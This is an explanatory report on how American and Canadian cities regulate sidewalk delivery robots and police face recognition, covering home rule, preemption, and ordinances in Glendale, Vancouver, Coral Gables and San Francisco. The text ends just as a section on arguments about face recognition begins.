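# City and county rules on robots, drones, face recognition and AI companions

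## What a city can regulate, and who can overrule it

City and county councils in the United States have written many of the first rules for AI companions and for machines that move through public places on their own. Glendale, in Los Angeles County, is typical. Serve Robotics began running food delivery robots on the city's pavements in January 2025. No city ordinance covered the robots and no law prohibited them, and on 31 March 2026 the council voted 3–2 to halt them temporarily, as Restaurant Business' *California city presses pause on food delivery robots* reported. By then or soon after, the company had made more than 17,000 deliveries from over 170 Glendale restaurants, according to CBS News' *Glendale sees robot delivery fleet boom*.

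Delivery robots, drones and robotaxis (cars that carry paying passengers with no human driver) are forms of embodied AI, which is artificial intelligence that senses and acts through a physical machine. These machines vary a good deal in how much they do alone. Glendale's staff used a scale on which a person fully controls the device at levels 0 to 2 and oversees it at level 3. The device runs independently within set conditions at level 4 and is fully automated only at level 5.

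Companion AI is a chatbot, doll or robot designed to act as a friend, partner or carer, and it may have no body. Face recognition, software that matches a face to a database, fits neither definition neatly. It belongs with the others because cities wrote rules for it early and because it works through cameras in the same streets. Police robots belong here too, though a human operator usually steers them.

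Local rules on all these technologies raise the questions of what they show about the risks people perceive and whether they spread to other cities, to states and to the national government. Answering either question requires some knowledge of the law, because a council can make rules only where higher governments allow it.

### Where a city's authority comes from

Police power is a government's general authority to protect health, safety and welfare. It covers restaurant inspections and speed limits, and has no special connection with police officers. In the United States, the states hold this power, and a city has whatever share its state gives it. The federal Constitution does not address how states and cities should divide authority, as *Home Rule Reinforcement* (2026), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, points out. In *Hunter v. City of Pittsburgh* (1907), the Supreme Court held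 that a state may modify or withdraw a city's powers as it pleases.

Dillon's rule is the strictest form of the principle that cities get their powers from the state. It is named after John F. Dillon, a nineteenth-century chief justice of Iowa who thought city governments unwise and extravagant. Under the rule, a city has only the powers that the state expressly grants, those that such a grant necessarily implies, and those indispensable to the city's declared purposes. A power that is merely convenient does not qualify, and if it is unclear whether a city has a power, the court decides against the city. This makes it harder for cities to regulate new machines. A legislature that listed its cities' powers decades ago did not list delivery robots, so a city has to argue that control of its pavements implies control of whatever drives along them.

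Home rule is a grant of broader authority to cities, usually in the state constitution. It can confer two things: initiative, the authority to act without asking the legislature first, and immunity, protection against the legislature undoing the result. The older form, which Missouri introduced in 1875, gives cities both, but only over "municipal affairs", a phrase courts have tended to read narrowly. The newer form, based on a model that the American Municipal Association published in 1953, gives cities nearly as much initiative as the legislature has, but lets the legislature override any local law. Most home rule states now use the newer form. In those states, a city can usually regulate a new technology before the state does, but the state can later override the city's rules.

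California has elements of both. Its charter cities, which have adopted their own charters, control municipal affairs, while other cities have the limited powers that state statutes give them, as the California State Treasurer's *Charter City Powers* explains. Separately, article XI, section 7 of the *California Constitution* lets every county and city make police and sanitary regulations within its limits, provided they are "not in conflict with general laws". Glendale can rely on that section to regulate robots without waiting for the state, though a challenger would start by arguing that its rules conflict with general laws.

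Immunity has given cities rather little protection in court. SCOCAblog's *Municipal taxes are almost always municipal affairs* refers to a survey of 20 recent California Supreme Court decisions on municipal affairs. The state won 12, and the cities' eight wins all concerned taxes or wages. Disputes that reach a state's highest court are not a fair sample of ordinary ordinances, so the ratio doesn't predict how other cases will go. But a city that defended a robotaxi rule as a purely municipal affair would find no precedent of that kind among the eight wins.

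Seventeen states added clauses to their constitutions between 1933 and 1982 to protect local autonomy, largely by telling judges to interpret city powers broadly. These clauses help cities when state law is ambiguous, but they do little when a legislature explicitly overrides a city, as legislatures increasingly do. Some legislatures now also penalize local officials or governments merely for having a forbidden rule, which legal scholars call punitive preemption.

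### The tools

Somerville, Massachusetts, was the second American city to ban face recognition. The councillor who sponsored the ban said in Governing's *How Should Government Regulate Emerging Technology?* that it was important to block the technology quickly and not wait for a more nuanced policy.

A moratorium is a temporary ban that gives a city time to write rules. In June 2026 Culver City, also in Los Angeles County, adopted one unrelated to AI, which stopped permits for new drive-throughs for 45 days while a permanent ordinance went to the planning commission, according to Culver City's *City Council Meeting Summary, June 8, 2026* (2026). Acting this quickly requires a larger majority, and a Culver City urgency ordinance needs four votes from a council of five. When staff proposed a similar halt on depots for driverless fleets in August, one member recused himself, so all four remaining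 members had to vote yes, and the proposal failed, according to Culver City Crossroads' *City Council Refuses Moratorium on AV Fleet Facilities* (2026).

When a city requires a permit for an activity, nobody may carry it on until the city agrees, and the city attaches conditions. Under a 2023 ordinance, the Los Angeles transport department issues permits to delivery-robot operators, with conditions on insurance, speed, hours of operation, fleet size and data sharing (City of Los Angeles, 2025).

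A pilot programme gives temporary permission, and the council decides again when it expires. In July 2026, Glendale's staff proposed a one-year pilot that would allow each of the city's two operators 25 robots, Butcher reported in *Council Votes to Implement PDD Pilot Program*.

Zoning controls what may happen on a piece of land, so cities can use it to regulate the places where machines park, charge or take off. It works best on uses the code already names. Culver City's code, last updated in October 2024, has no definitions or standards for driverless-fleet facilities, according to the city's *City Council Meeting Summary, August 10, 2026* (2026), and staff wanted the 45 days to write some.

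A business licence is permission to trade in a city, usually for a fee. Several Glendale council members noticed that licensing the robots could bring in revenue, so revenue may be a motive even when a rule's stated purpose is safety.

When a city limits its own purchases, it regulates the buyer instead of the seller. After its ban, Somerville passed a surveillance-approval ordinance. Police who want a new surveillance tool must explain it to the council in writing. The council then discusses it in public, with expert testimony, and votes.

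A lawsuit is usually the last resort, and either side can file one. In November 2025, Santa Monica's council voted 6–0 to end overnight hours at the robotaxi company Waymo's charging stations, where neighbours had complained of headlights and beeping all night. The stations began closing overnight only after a judge ordered it, nine months after the vote.

Cities can also influence companies through the land they own. In October 2026 the Santa Monica council authorised talks on letting Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, park up to 150 cars at the main library and other city sites for more than $500,000 a year, according to *Santa Monica Moves Forward with Zoox Robotaxi Parking Agreement* (Hall, 2026). A city can often put conditions in a lease that it would struggle to impose by ordinance, but leasing also gives it an interest in keeping the tenant.

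### Private companies and the city's own departments

The Los Angeles permits bind private firms, while Somerville's approval ordinance binds people who work for the city. When a council instructs its own police department, it acts as employer and customer, and vendors have little ground to complain because nobody has a right to a city contract. When it regulates a company, the company can argue that the council lacked the power to make the rule or that a higher law overrides it.

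That may be part of why cities moved early on face recognition. The advocacy group Fight for the Future counted 21 local governments outside Vermont that had, at some point before March 2023, banned police from using it. Such a rule is limited to the agencies it names. A 2021 Virginia law blocked local police from using face recognition directly but left a loophole that let state police use it on their behalf.

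Police tools are also a small part of what cities do with AI. *Algorithmic Governance in the United States* (Dedyaev, 2026) compared thirty government uses of AI and found that federal agencies most often use it for surveillance and enforcement, while city governments tend to use it for everyday services. Thirty cases are too few to give reliable proportions, but they suggest that a city's rules on face recognition may not reflect its general attitude to AI.

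### Three forms of preemption

Preemption occurs when a higher government's law overrides a lower government's rule. The Congressional Research Service's primer *Federal Preemption* (2019) describes how federal law preempts state law, and its categories are also a workable guide to how federal or state law preempts city law.

Express preemption is the simplest kind, because the higher law explicitly displaces the lower one. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which regulates the developers of the most powerful AI models, displaces any city or county rule adopted on or after 1 January 2025 that specifically concerns how those developers manage catastrophic risk. The statute limits that term to dangers on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. The governor signed the bill in late September 2025,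 so the clause also covers rules adopted almost nine months earlier. It does not affect local rules on other matters, such as delivery robots blocking wheelchair ramps.

Field preemption can apply even when Congress hasn't explicitly barred state or local rules. Courts infer it when federal regulation of a subject is so thorough, or the federal interest so dominant, that there is no room for state or local regulation, even if it agrees with federal law. Aircraft noise is one such field. In *City of Burbank v. Lockheed Air Terminal* (1973), the Supreme Court struck down a Burbank ordinance that banned jets from taking off from the local airport late at night.

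Conflict preemption has two forms. In the first, nobody can obey both laws. If a federal rule required every delivery drone to carry a flashing light and a city forbade flashing lights on drones, the city's rule would be preempted. In the second, people can obey both laws, but the lower law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that a car without a driver's airbag was negligently designed, because a federal standard had deliberately left carmakers a choice of restraint systems. The claim failed even though the federal statute's express preemption clause did not cover it, so checking for an express clause is not enough to tell whether a city rule is preempted.

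City rules sometimes survive claims that federal law preempts them. Federal statutes often contain savings clauses, which preserve the authority of a "State" to regulate some matter, and the Supreme Court has twice read "State" to include cities to which a state delegates its authority. On that reasoning, the Court allowed local pesticide ordinances in 1991 and city safety rules for tow trucks in 2002. But in 2016 it held that its presumption against preemption no longer applies when a federal statute contains an express preemption clause.

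### What the evidence can show

An ordinance is good evidence that a council majority thought a problem worth acting on and believed it had the power to act. Because of these limits, the lack of an ordinance does not show that a city is unconcerned. A city with no drone ordinance may have residents who dislike drones and an attorney who believes, based on the Burbank decision, that federal law would override one. Court rulings settle who had authority but seldom whether the danger was real. Councils can also change course quickly. Glendale never adopted its moratorium, and in July 2026 its council chose a citywide pilot instead, again by 3–2.

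Records of crashes, complaints and trips after a rule takes effect come closer to measuring harm. But much of this data comes from the companies, and the rules were not assigned to cities at random. Serve's representative told the Glendale council that 20,000 robot deliveries meant 20,000 fewer car trips, which is true only if every meal would otherwise have been delivered by car.

Surveys and hearings are most relevant to perceived risk, but their results depend heavily on who takes part. Glendale's staff surveyed 38 businesses. The 13 restaurants that used the robots rated their usefulness at 7.5 out of 10, while several shops that did not use them worried about pedestrian safety and crowded pavements. Because the survey covered only businesses, it did not measure what pedestrians thought. Hearings are biased toward people who care enough to give up an evening.

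Understanding how these rules spread requires studies of policy diffusion, the process by which one government's rule changes the chance that others adopt it. There is some direct evidence of borrowing. Glendale's staff, for example, reviewed neighbouring cities' regulations before recommending a framework. More often, researchers have only the adoption dates, which can mislead. If one company launches in several neighbouring cities within a year, their councils may pass similar rules without looking at one another's.

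## Ordinances on sidewalk delivery robots

San Francisco was among the first American cities to write a law on sidewalk delivery robots, the small, slow wheeled machines that statutes often call personal delivery devices. In May 2017 Norman Yee, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, proposed banning them from carrying goods on sidewalks because they might get in the way of elderly people, children and people with disabilities, according to *High-Tech Haven San Francisco May Kick Delivery Robots to the Curb* (Darrow, 2017). Yelp's meal delivery service had already begun offering robot delivery in two neighbourhoods, using machines from a start-up called Marble that moved at 3 to 4 miles an hour while people monitored them from close by. It was unclear whether any robot had hit anyone.

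In December 2017 the board passed a permit scheme instead of the ban, allowing the robots for testing only. Each company could run at most three, and the whole city could have no more than nine at a time. The robots had to keep to industrial districts with wide pavements, travel no faster than 3 miles an hour and have a human attendant within 30 feet. The attendant rule probably mattered most to the companies, because a robot that needs an attendant doesn't save on wages. San Francisco issued its first permit in 2019 to the delivery company Postmates, whose robotics division later became Serve.

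Later councils have mostly chosen from the same limits on how many robots can operate, where they can go and how fast they can travel. Their rules differ more in what happens if the council takes no further action, since a ban stays in force but a pilot program expires.

| City | Date | Instrument | Main reason | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | December 2017 | Testing permits, after a proposed ban | Obstruction of vulnerable pedestrians | First permit issued in 2019 |
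| Toronto | December 2021 | Ban until a provincial pilot exists | Barriers for disabled people | Council ordered consultation after the ban |
| Chicago | 2022 | Pilot | Companies promised fewer short car trips | Needs council action to continue past May 2027 |
| Jackson, Wyoming | February 2025 | Ban | Crowded, narrow streets | Passed unanimously |
| Glendale | March 2026 | Vote for a moratorium | No rules and no count of the robots | Council chose a pilot in July 2026 |
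| Vancouver | May 2026 | Six-month pilot | Innovation and lower emissions | Motion to drop it on the agenda for 18 November 2026 |
| Coral Gables, Florida | 2026 | Operating rules | Robots failing to yield | Operator has six months to comply |
| Culver City | August 2026 | One-year pilot | Fewer short car trips | Approved with no votes against |

### Bans

Toronto's council banned "automated micro-utility devices" from pavements and cycle lanes in December 2021 (Carey, 2021, *Toronto city council votes to ban pavement robots*). The ban was to last until Ontario had a pilot scheme in place. The city's accessibility advisory committee, made up of councillors and members of the public, had asked for restrictions because it feared that the robots would impede people with low mobility or poor sight, older people and children, some of whom might not notice one coming.

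The ban stopped the company Tiny Mile, which had been delivering in the city since September 2020. Its robots were hardly autonomous, since human operators steered them remotely from a central office at up to 6 kilometres an hour. This did not weaken the committee's case, because walking into a robot is just as much of a problem for a blind pedestrian when a person is steering it.

Ignacio Tartavull, Tiny Mile's chief executive, complained that the decision had involved no research. The timing partly supports his complaint, because the robots had been running for 15 months before the council told its transport manager to consult entrepreneurs, manufacturers, disabled people and the police. The council also planned a "Transportation Innovation Challenge" on sidewalk robots for the second quarter of 2022.

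David Lepofsky, who chairs an alliance that campaigns for Ontario's disability law, disagreed. The law required the province to become accessible by 2025, and Ontario was already far behind, so Lepofsky thought the city should not allow new barriers. Tartavull wanted the robots to continue until someone showed harm, but Lepofsky did not want disabled people to bear the risk while the city gathered evidence.

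Knoxville, Tennessee, banned the robots in 2024. Jackson, a resort town in Wyoming, voted unanimously on 3 February 2025 to ban self-propelled delivery devices from its sidewalks, streets and pathways, as Smith reported for Buckrail, a local news site. The town had recently received a public comment asking it to allow them, which suggests no company was operating there yet. That would have made a ban easier, because no restaurant would lose a service.

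In support of Jackson's ordinance, town attorney Lea Colasuonno told councillors that the streets were already too crowded and that police and public works employees could not cope with another kind of traffic moving at its own speed. Councillors agreed that the streets and pavements were too narrow. The ordinance also keeps scooters and skateboards out of the town centre but exempts those making deliveries, so it seems that a person can bring a meal downtown on an electric scooter but a robot cannot.

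### Glendale's moratorium

Glendale had a harder decision, because by March 2026 Serve's robots had been on its pavements for more than a year. Councilmember Ardy Kassakhian had wanted a moratorium since they first appeared and pointed out that neighbouring Burbank and Pasadena do not permit them, according to Butcher's *Delivery Robots Halted in the City*. Councilmember Vartan Gharpetian, who also voted for the halt, asked how many there were and where they had come from, but nobody seemed to know. Restaurant Business reported that a council member had seen a robot with a missing wheel blocking a wheelchair ramp.

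Mayor Ara Najarian voted against a moratorium, calling it "a knee-jerk reaction". Najarian argued that human couriers, who double-park, open their doors into traffic and run across the road, were worse than the robots. Councilmember Dan Brotman made a similar case about cars. Kassakhian, on the other side, worried about the livelihoods of delivery workers, while Brotman thought replacing a driver with a robot would be a good thing.

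Accounts of the council's decision differ. Restaurant Business reported that the council had approved a moratorium and that Serve would have to pause. Butcher described a 3–2 vote to "bring back" a moratorium, which usually means telling staff to draft a text for a later vote. Butcher's version fits later events better, since no moratorium ever took effect. The July pilot did give Gharpetian a numerical limit on each operator's fleet.

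In Los Angeles County, a single city can achieve little by stopping delivery robots, because their legal status can change at the city boundary. Serve responded by saying it was moving its Glendale robots to nearby parts of Los Angeles, where they are legal. Santa Monica and West Hollywood also have them.

### Pilots in Culver City and Chicago

Culver City approved a one-year pilot on 10 August 2026, with three council members voting for it and the other two recusing themselves. The council left most of the detail to staff, whom it authorised to finish a user agreement for the operators and a set of operating regulations. According to Culver City, the robots typically travel at under 5 miles an hour and stay within a two-mile radius. Delivery robots navigate with cameras, so allowing a fleet also means allowing a good deal of filming. Martin-Straw (2026) reported in *City Approves Pilot Program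 for Delivery Robots* that the city clerk, Alicia Ide, said the user agreement would strongly emphasise what data the companies could collect and with whom they could share it.

Jonas Pierce of Coco Robotics, the second operator, said it made no sense to send a two-ton car less than a mile with a one-pound burrito. Coco and Serve told the council that their robots can cut local delivery emissions by 16 per cent on average and that the two companies employ more than 150 people in the Los Angeles region. The emissions figure has the same weakness as Serve's claim in Glendale about car trips saved.

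Chicago's pilot is older and larger. The city council approved it in 2022, and about 100 robots from Coco and Serve now operate there, according to Hoodline's *Chicago Alderman Blocks Delivery Robot Expansion After Backlash* (2026). The companies hold permits for emerging businesses and have to file injury reports. The pilot will end after May 2027 unless the council acts, so the robots' supporters need to win a vote to continue it, and a divided or busy council could let it lapse without voting against it.

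Chicago's aldermen, who each represent one ward on the council, can also restrict the robots in their own wards. In early 2026 Alderman Daniel La Spata refused to let either company expand further into the 1st Ward, after holding a public meeting and a ward survey in which 83 per cent of respondents strongly disagreed with expansion. Coco could keep its existing area east of Wood Street.

Residents and disability advocates complained that robots stopped in the middle of pavements, got in the way of wheelchairs and walking frames, and caused confusion at kerb ramps and crossings. A petition organiser had collected thousands of signatures and hundreds of incident reports. Restaurant Business reported that two robots were filmed breaking bus shelter glass at about the same time. The companies replied that their machines move at walking pace, slow down near people and replace short car trips.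 After four years, the pilot had still not settled questions such as who has the right of way and who is liable when a robot hits someone, according to Hoodline.

### Vancouver's pilot

Vancouver has the fullest record of a council debating conditions. Robots named Hugo, Raja and Angie briefly delivered for Pizza Hut in the city's West End in 2022, according to Global News' *Delivery robots could be coming back to Vancouver’s streets* (2026). Serve later proposed a pilot to the mayor's office, councillors and the British Columbia government. On 6 May 2026, Councillor Mike Klassen moved that staff develop a six-month pilot with Serve in downtown Vancouver and Kitsilano, starting in the autumn. Vancouver City Council's *Report to Council* (2026) records the debate and the votes.

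Supporters argued that electric robots would reduce emissions and help the city embrace new technology, Daily Hive reported. The Business Council of British Columbia, the province's main business lobby, was also in favour. Its *Why food delivery robots should roll in Vancouver* described a small fleet on a defined set of streets, which the city could extend or end depending on the results. All six members of the public who addressed the meeting supported the motion.

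The Canadian National Institute for the Blind opposed sidewalk robots, though none of the six speakers took its side. Councillor Lucy Maloney cited its opposition when she asked colleagues to send the motion back to staff. She wanted legal advice on whether the robots would deny disabled people access to sidewalks, contrary to the province's Human Rights Code. Her request failed, with six members voting against it.

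Councillor Rebecca Bligh then tried to keep the pilot and add conditions. Bligh's amendment would have:

- capped the fleet at twelve robots across both districts;
- excluded the busiest pedestrian areas, narrow pavements and places next to schools and transit hubs, where staff judged the risk unacceptable;
- made operators yield to pedestrians at all times, carry insurance, accept full liability and be able to remove a stranded robot quickly;
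- required regular data on incidents, complaints and effects on accessibility;
- made staff set out, before the first robot ran, what results would lead the city to change, suspend or end the pilot.

It also asked staff to work with "industry partners, including Serve", whereas Klassen's motion named only Serve. Six members also voted against this. The original pilot then passed, with Maloney and Councillor Sean Orr opposed and Bligh and Councillor Pete Fry abstaining.

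The approved motion described "a fleet" without giving its size. It required staff to report their findings afterwards but not to define failure beforehand. Staff could still impose most of Bligh's conditions themselves, as staff in Culver City can. But the council had voted down the small fleet that the Business Council had used as a selling point. It had also made a bad result harder to recognise, because people can explain away a few blocked ramps if no limit was set in advance.

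The council asked the mayor to write to the British Columbia government for confirmation that a 2023 change to the Motor Vehicle Act authorised the robots as "designated micro-utility devices". Toronto banned the robots pending a provincial scheme. Both cities treated provincial permission as still necessary, although their councils wanted opposite results.

Maloney remained opposed after the vote, citing the effect on jobs and the difficulties for blind pedestrians and wheelchair users (Asian Pacific Post, *Vancouver's AI Data Centre Divide Deepens*). An election followed, and by mid-November Fry, who had abstained in May, was mayor (Hyslop, 2026, *Vancouver Council Passes 'the People's Audit'*).

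For the meeting of 18 November, Maloney submitted a motion directing staff to rescind their work on the pilot. In *Restoring Vancouver’s Leadership as an Inclusive, Compassionate and Resilient City*, Maloney (2026) objects that the robots privatise public space, create accessibility barriers and affect local jobs. The robots were one item in a package that also covered building rules, a bicycle lane, speed limits and electric vehicle chargers, so a vote on the whole package would be weak evidence of councillors’ views on robots. Whether the council adopted the robot item is unconfirmed.

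### State laws that treat robots as pedestrians

Florida law stops cities from banning delivery robots or deciding how many operate, and it gives a robot on the sidewalk the same rights as a pedestrian, according to the Miami Herald's *Changes are coming for the food delivery robots in Coral Gables*. A Florida city therefore could not copy Toronto's ban or Glendale's limit of 25 robots per operator.

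Traffic codes generally keep motor vehicles off the sidewalk, so a delivery robot that travels there needs either its own detailed rules or a place in an existing category. Once a state legislature classes it as a pedestrian, it can use sidewalks and crossings across the state and must obey the same signals as people on foot. This also makes the robots hard for a city to exclude, because cities ordinarily have no power to limit the number of pedestrians.

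Florida's statute does not give robots quite the same status as people, however. Robots must yield to human pedestrians and not interfere with them unreasonably. Cities and counties can adopt regulations for the robots' safe operation, but a city cannot decide whether to allow the robots.

Coral Gables, near Miami, used that power when its commission voted unanimously for restrictions proposed by Vice Mayor Rhonda Anderson. Robots may travel at no more than 7 miles an hour on sidewalks and must always yield to pedestrians. They may not wait on a public sidewalk or verge for more than 30 minutes unless they are collecting or delivering food. Serve has six months to comply. Mayor Vince Lago suggested the speed limit as a compromise between the 6 miles an hour Anderson wanted and the 8 Serve preferred for efficiency. Miami Beach had already adopted its own restrictions, and the city of Miami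 was considering some.

The debate was mainly about what it means for a robot to yield. Anderson said the robots kept to the middle of the pavement and did not move aside for people with wheelchairs, walking frames or pushchairs. Yariel Diaz of Serve said the middle is the safest place for them, away from opening car doors and people stepping in from the street. If a robot cannot quickly get out of the way, it stops until a remote human supervisor decides what to do.

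Commissioner Ariel Fernandez had seen the robots stop and let pedestrians go first. Anderson replied that a stopped robot can still force a wheelchair user to reverse, and called this a clear violation of the Americans with Disabilities Act, the main federal law on disability access. They can both be right, since stopping prevents a collision but does not help someone who cannot get past. Fernandez and another commissioner, Melissa Castro, preferred to wait until Serve had presented its robots and answered questions, but both voted for the rules. Anderson had been talking to the company for months and saw no improvement.

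State law already requires robots to yield, so the ordinance's yielding requirement mainly gives the city its own rule to enforce. Commissioners also wanted to restrict the advertisements that robots carry and discussed banning them altogether. Serve's lobbyist called the concerns "abstract" and said the company would not give up the potential revenue. A limit on advertising is much less clearly about safe operation than a limit on speed, so anyone challenging the Coral Gables rules under the state statute would probably begin with advertising.

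### The companies behind the statutes

Robot companies helped write these state laws from the start. Virginia passed the first in early 2017, a few months before Yee proposed a ban in San Francisco. The technology site Recode reported at the time that the bill's two sponsors had drafted it with Starship Technologies, a robot maker. Virginia's law let robots of up to 50 pounds travel on sidewalks at up to 10 miles an hour under remote supervision, but it allowed cities to set stricter rules or ban the robots. Florida's law, passed later that year, did not let cities ban them, which is why Coral Gables can only set speed limits and waiting times. Amazon and FedEx, which were each developing a robot, later pressed state legislatures for similar laws.

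Companies prefer to seek state laws because one statute can open every city in a state, whereas in Los Angeles County they have had to negotiate with one council after another. In 2017, legislators had few other people to ask about robots that hardly anyone had seen. Company drafting probably influences what a law covers, though it does not by itself make the law unsafe. A manufacturer can readily supply a robot's weight and top speed, but it has less reason to ask how many robots a sidewalk can hold. Glendale and Bligh tried to settle that question, but Florida cities are not allowed to.

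Companies also lobby city governments. Vancouver's motion grew out of a proposal from Serve and named no other operator. In Coral Gables, Diaz, who spoke to the commission as Serve's director of accessibility, was also its director of government relations, and two lobbyists appeared for the company. In autumn 2025, transport officials in Washington, D.C., resisted efforts to fast-track rules for delivery robots, Restaurant Business reported.

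More cities will soon have to deal with the robots. Starship, which had offered deliveries on more than 60 university campuses, is moving its 1,200 robots to cities (King, 2026, *Delivery Robots Abandon College Campuses Like A Failed Military Occupation*). As a landowner, a university can refuse to renew the company's contract, but a Florida city that receives some of the robots will not have that choice.

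## Rules for the city's own police: face recognition and armed robots

Most American city councils can stop their own police department from getting cameras. San Francisco was the first to use that power against face recognition. Its Board of Supervisors voted for a ban on 14 May 2019 and passed an amended version on 4 June by 10 votes to 1, with Supervisor Catherine Stefani against. The ban became law without Mayor London Breed's signature.

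The amended text is the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 107-19* (2019). Most of its 22 pages set up a procedure for deciding which surveillance tools city departments may have, and a single subsection bans face recognition.

### What San Francisco banned

The ordinance defines face recognition as an automated or semi-automated process that helps identify or verify a person from their face. This covers searching for a stranger in a database of mugshots, but it also covers a phone that checks its owner's face before unlocking, which caused trouble later.

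No city department may "obtain, retain, access, or use" the technology or any information that comes from it. If the rule did not cover information, a detective could send a photograph to a neighbouring police force and ask for a name, much as Virginia's 2021 law let local police go through the state police.

There are three exemptions:

- A department that receives a match it did not ask for has not broken the law, provided it records the fact in its annual report.
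- The ban does not apply to federally regulated facilities at the airport and the port.
- The district attorney and the sheriff can exempt an investigation or prosecution by certifying in writing that they need a particular tool. They must also explain why the ordinance would obstruct their work, or declare that even the explanation would obstruct it.

San Francisco's voters elect the district attorney and the sheriff, so the board has less authority over them than over the police department. The ordinance binds only the city, so private companies did not need an exemption. *San Francisco Bans Facial Recognition Technology Amidst Wave of Government Scrutiny*, a note by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine for companies that sell face recognition systems, pointed out that a shop or a landlord could go on scanning faces.

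In an emergency that threatens death or serious injury, a department may use a surveillance tool for up to seven days without following the ordinance. This exception probably does not cover face recognition, because the ban on face recognition applies "notwithstanding the provisions of this Chapter", and the emergency clause is one of those provisions.

### Approval for every other tool

The ordinance's list of surveillance technology includes licence plate readers, gunshot detectors, body cameras, and software that monitors social media or forecasts crime. A department needs the board's approval before it seeks money for such a tool, accepts one as a gift or a loan, or uses one it already has for a new purpose or in a new place. It also needs approval to receive data regularly from somebody else's equipment. Vendors often lend police departments equipment for a trial, so a rule that covered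 only purchases would have missed a lot of equipment.

Under the 2019 procedure, the department first wrote an impact report covering where it would use the tool, what the tool would cost, how it could affect civil rights, and what other governments had experienced with it. The city's Committee on Information Technology turned the report into a policy that set out the permitted uses, how long the department could keep the data, and which other agencies could receive it. The committee then held a public hearing and made a recommendation, and the board voted. The board said it would approve a tool only if the benefits outweighed the costs, the policy protected civil liberties, and the tool's use would not affect any community disproportionately.

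Departments had 60 days to list the tools they already owned and 180 days to propose policies for them. They could keep using those tools until the board acted, even if they were slow with the paperwork.

Any person could sue the city over a violation after giving it 30 days to correct the problem. The court could order the city to comply and had to award legal fees to a plaintiff who won, but the ordinance did not provide for damages. An earlier draft made knowing misuse a misdemeanour, but the board appears to have dropped that clause before the final vote. Under the ordinance, an individual officer therefore faced, at most, whatever discipline the policy for that tool provided.

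### How the ordinance has changed

City-issued phones already had built-in face recognition, so possessing one was unlawful under the 2019 definition. In December, the San Francisco Board of Supervisors fixed this with *Ordinance No. 286-19* (2019). A department may now keep a device with the manufacturer's built-in face recognition if it needs the device for other work, cannot delete the function and does not use it. The amendment also limited the right to sue to people affected by a violation that the city has failed to correct within 30 days.

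The amendment also limited the ban to face recognition "on City-issued software or a City-issued product or device". It is somewhat unclear whether this covers a match that an outside agency makes on its own system. But an officer who reads the result on a city computer is accessing it on a city device, and the exemption for unrequested matches would be pointless if officers could lawfully request them. The San Francisco Police Department lists an addendum on face recognition use among its reports for 2022, so the reporting clause has at least produced a record.

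Voters made a bigger change in March 2024 by passing Proposition E. Under the text that American Legal Publishing maintains for the city, police may now buy and use a new surveillance tool for a year before they send the board a policy. After that, they may keep using it unless the board passes an ordinance rejecting the policy. Board inaction, which in effect blocked new tools before 2024, now allows them.

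Proposition E also exempted police drones and public safety cameras from the procedure. The police chief decides on the cameras after a community meeting, according to the San Francisco Police Department's *Chapter 19*. The wording of the face recognition ban did not change, but the cameras and drones are now exempt from the whole chapter that contains it. If police ever connected them to face recognition, the city's lawyers could argue that the ban did not apply.

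In December 2024, the San Francisco Board of Supervisors itself loosened the procedure with *Ordinance No. 284-24* (2024), whose stated aim was to reduce paperwork. Departments now write their own policies and report every two years instead of annually. The board also deleted the requirement to report how often a department shared data with outside bodies and on what legal basis. Two years later, critics of police cameras in other cities wanted this kind of information.

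### Bans, approval laws and Portland's rule for businesses

San Francisco adopted a ban and an approval procedure together, but a city can have one without the other. In 2018 Berkeley unanimously passed an approval law that contained no ban. San Francisco modelled its procedure on Berkeley's, according to the City of Berkeley's *Adopt an Ordinance Amending Berkeley Municipal Code Chapter 2.99* (2019), a proposal to Berkeley's council to copy San Francisco's ban.

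| Design | Example | Can police use face recognition? | Can a shop scan its customers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on government use | San Francisco, 2019 | No | Yes |
| Approval law without a ban | Berkeley, 2018 | Only if the council approves | Yes |
| Ban covering government and business | Portland, Oregon, 2020 | No | No |

Whether a city bans a technology or requires approval for it, the police need a council majority to use it. But an approval law gives the department a form to fill in and a hearing date, while a ban requires someone to publicly propose repealing a civil rights measure. San Francisco's experience suggests that this difference matters, because its approval procedure has lost much of its force over the police while its ban remains.

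An approval law covers tools that nobody has thought to ban, and it lets a council change its mind as it learns more. Berkeley's memo described surveillance technology as "inherently dangerous to civil liberties", and the law made the city explain in advance why each tool was in the public interest. The weakness is that a council has to pay attention every time. Most council members are not experts in surveillance, and the department that wants the tool usually writes the documents they rely on.

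Portland's council went further in September 2020, when it unanimously passed two ordinances. One took effect immediately and barred city bureaus from using face recognition. The other barred private entities from using it in places of public accommodation from January 2021, which made Portland the first American city to restrict businesses in this way. The private ban covers places that offer goods or services to the public, such as shops, restaurants and hotels, but not homes or private clubs. A grocery, for example, could no longer use face recognition to check shoppers against a list of suspected thieves.

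Portland's ban on private use has exceptions for companies that need face recognition to comply with another law, people unlocking their own or their employer's devices, and face detection in social media apps. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue for damages or $1,000 a day, whichever is greater. People who sue under San Francisco's ordinance can get only a court order, so a Portland business risks more money than San Francisco's police department does.

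### Why police are easier to bind than companies

A council employs and funds its police department, so it can enforce a rule directly. It can refuse to fund a tool, decline to renew the contract for it or order the department to switch it off.

Federal law is also less likely to preempt these rules. In a 1993 case about the clean-up of Boston Harbor, the Supreme Court held that federal labour law did not displace a public agency's conditions on its own construction project, because the agency was acting as an owner and not as a regulator. A city that declines to buy face recognition is in much the same position.

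A private company can dispute the city's authority, claim preemption, or raise constitutional objections, for example that the rule burdens trade between states. Rules for companies are also harder to enforce than rules for the city's own police, because the city has no supervisor inside a grocery and may never learn what software runs behind the cameras. This is probably why Portland relies on lawsuits by customers.

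A council cannot always simply give orders, even to local police. Elected sheriffs and prosecutors answer to the voters, and San Francisco's rules include exemptions for them. A mayor may run the police department and hold a veto. The New Bedford Light reported that in 2026 the council's attorney in New Bedford, Massachusetts, had to work out whether the council had any authority over the police department's licence plate cameras. A city's rules for its own police also do not bind the county, state and federal officers who work in the same streets.

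### The arguments about face recognition

Councils heard three main arguments in 2019 and 2020, two against face recognition and one for it. Later tests have affected them quite differently.

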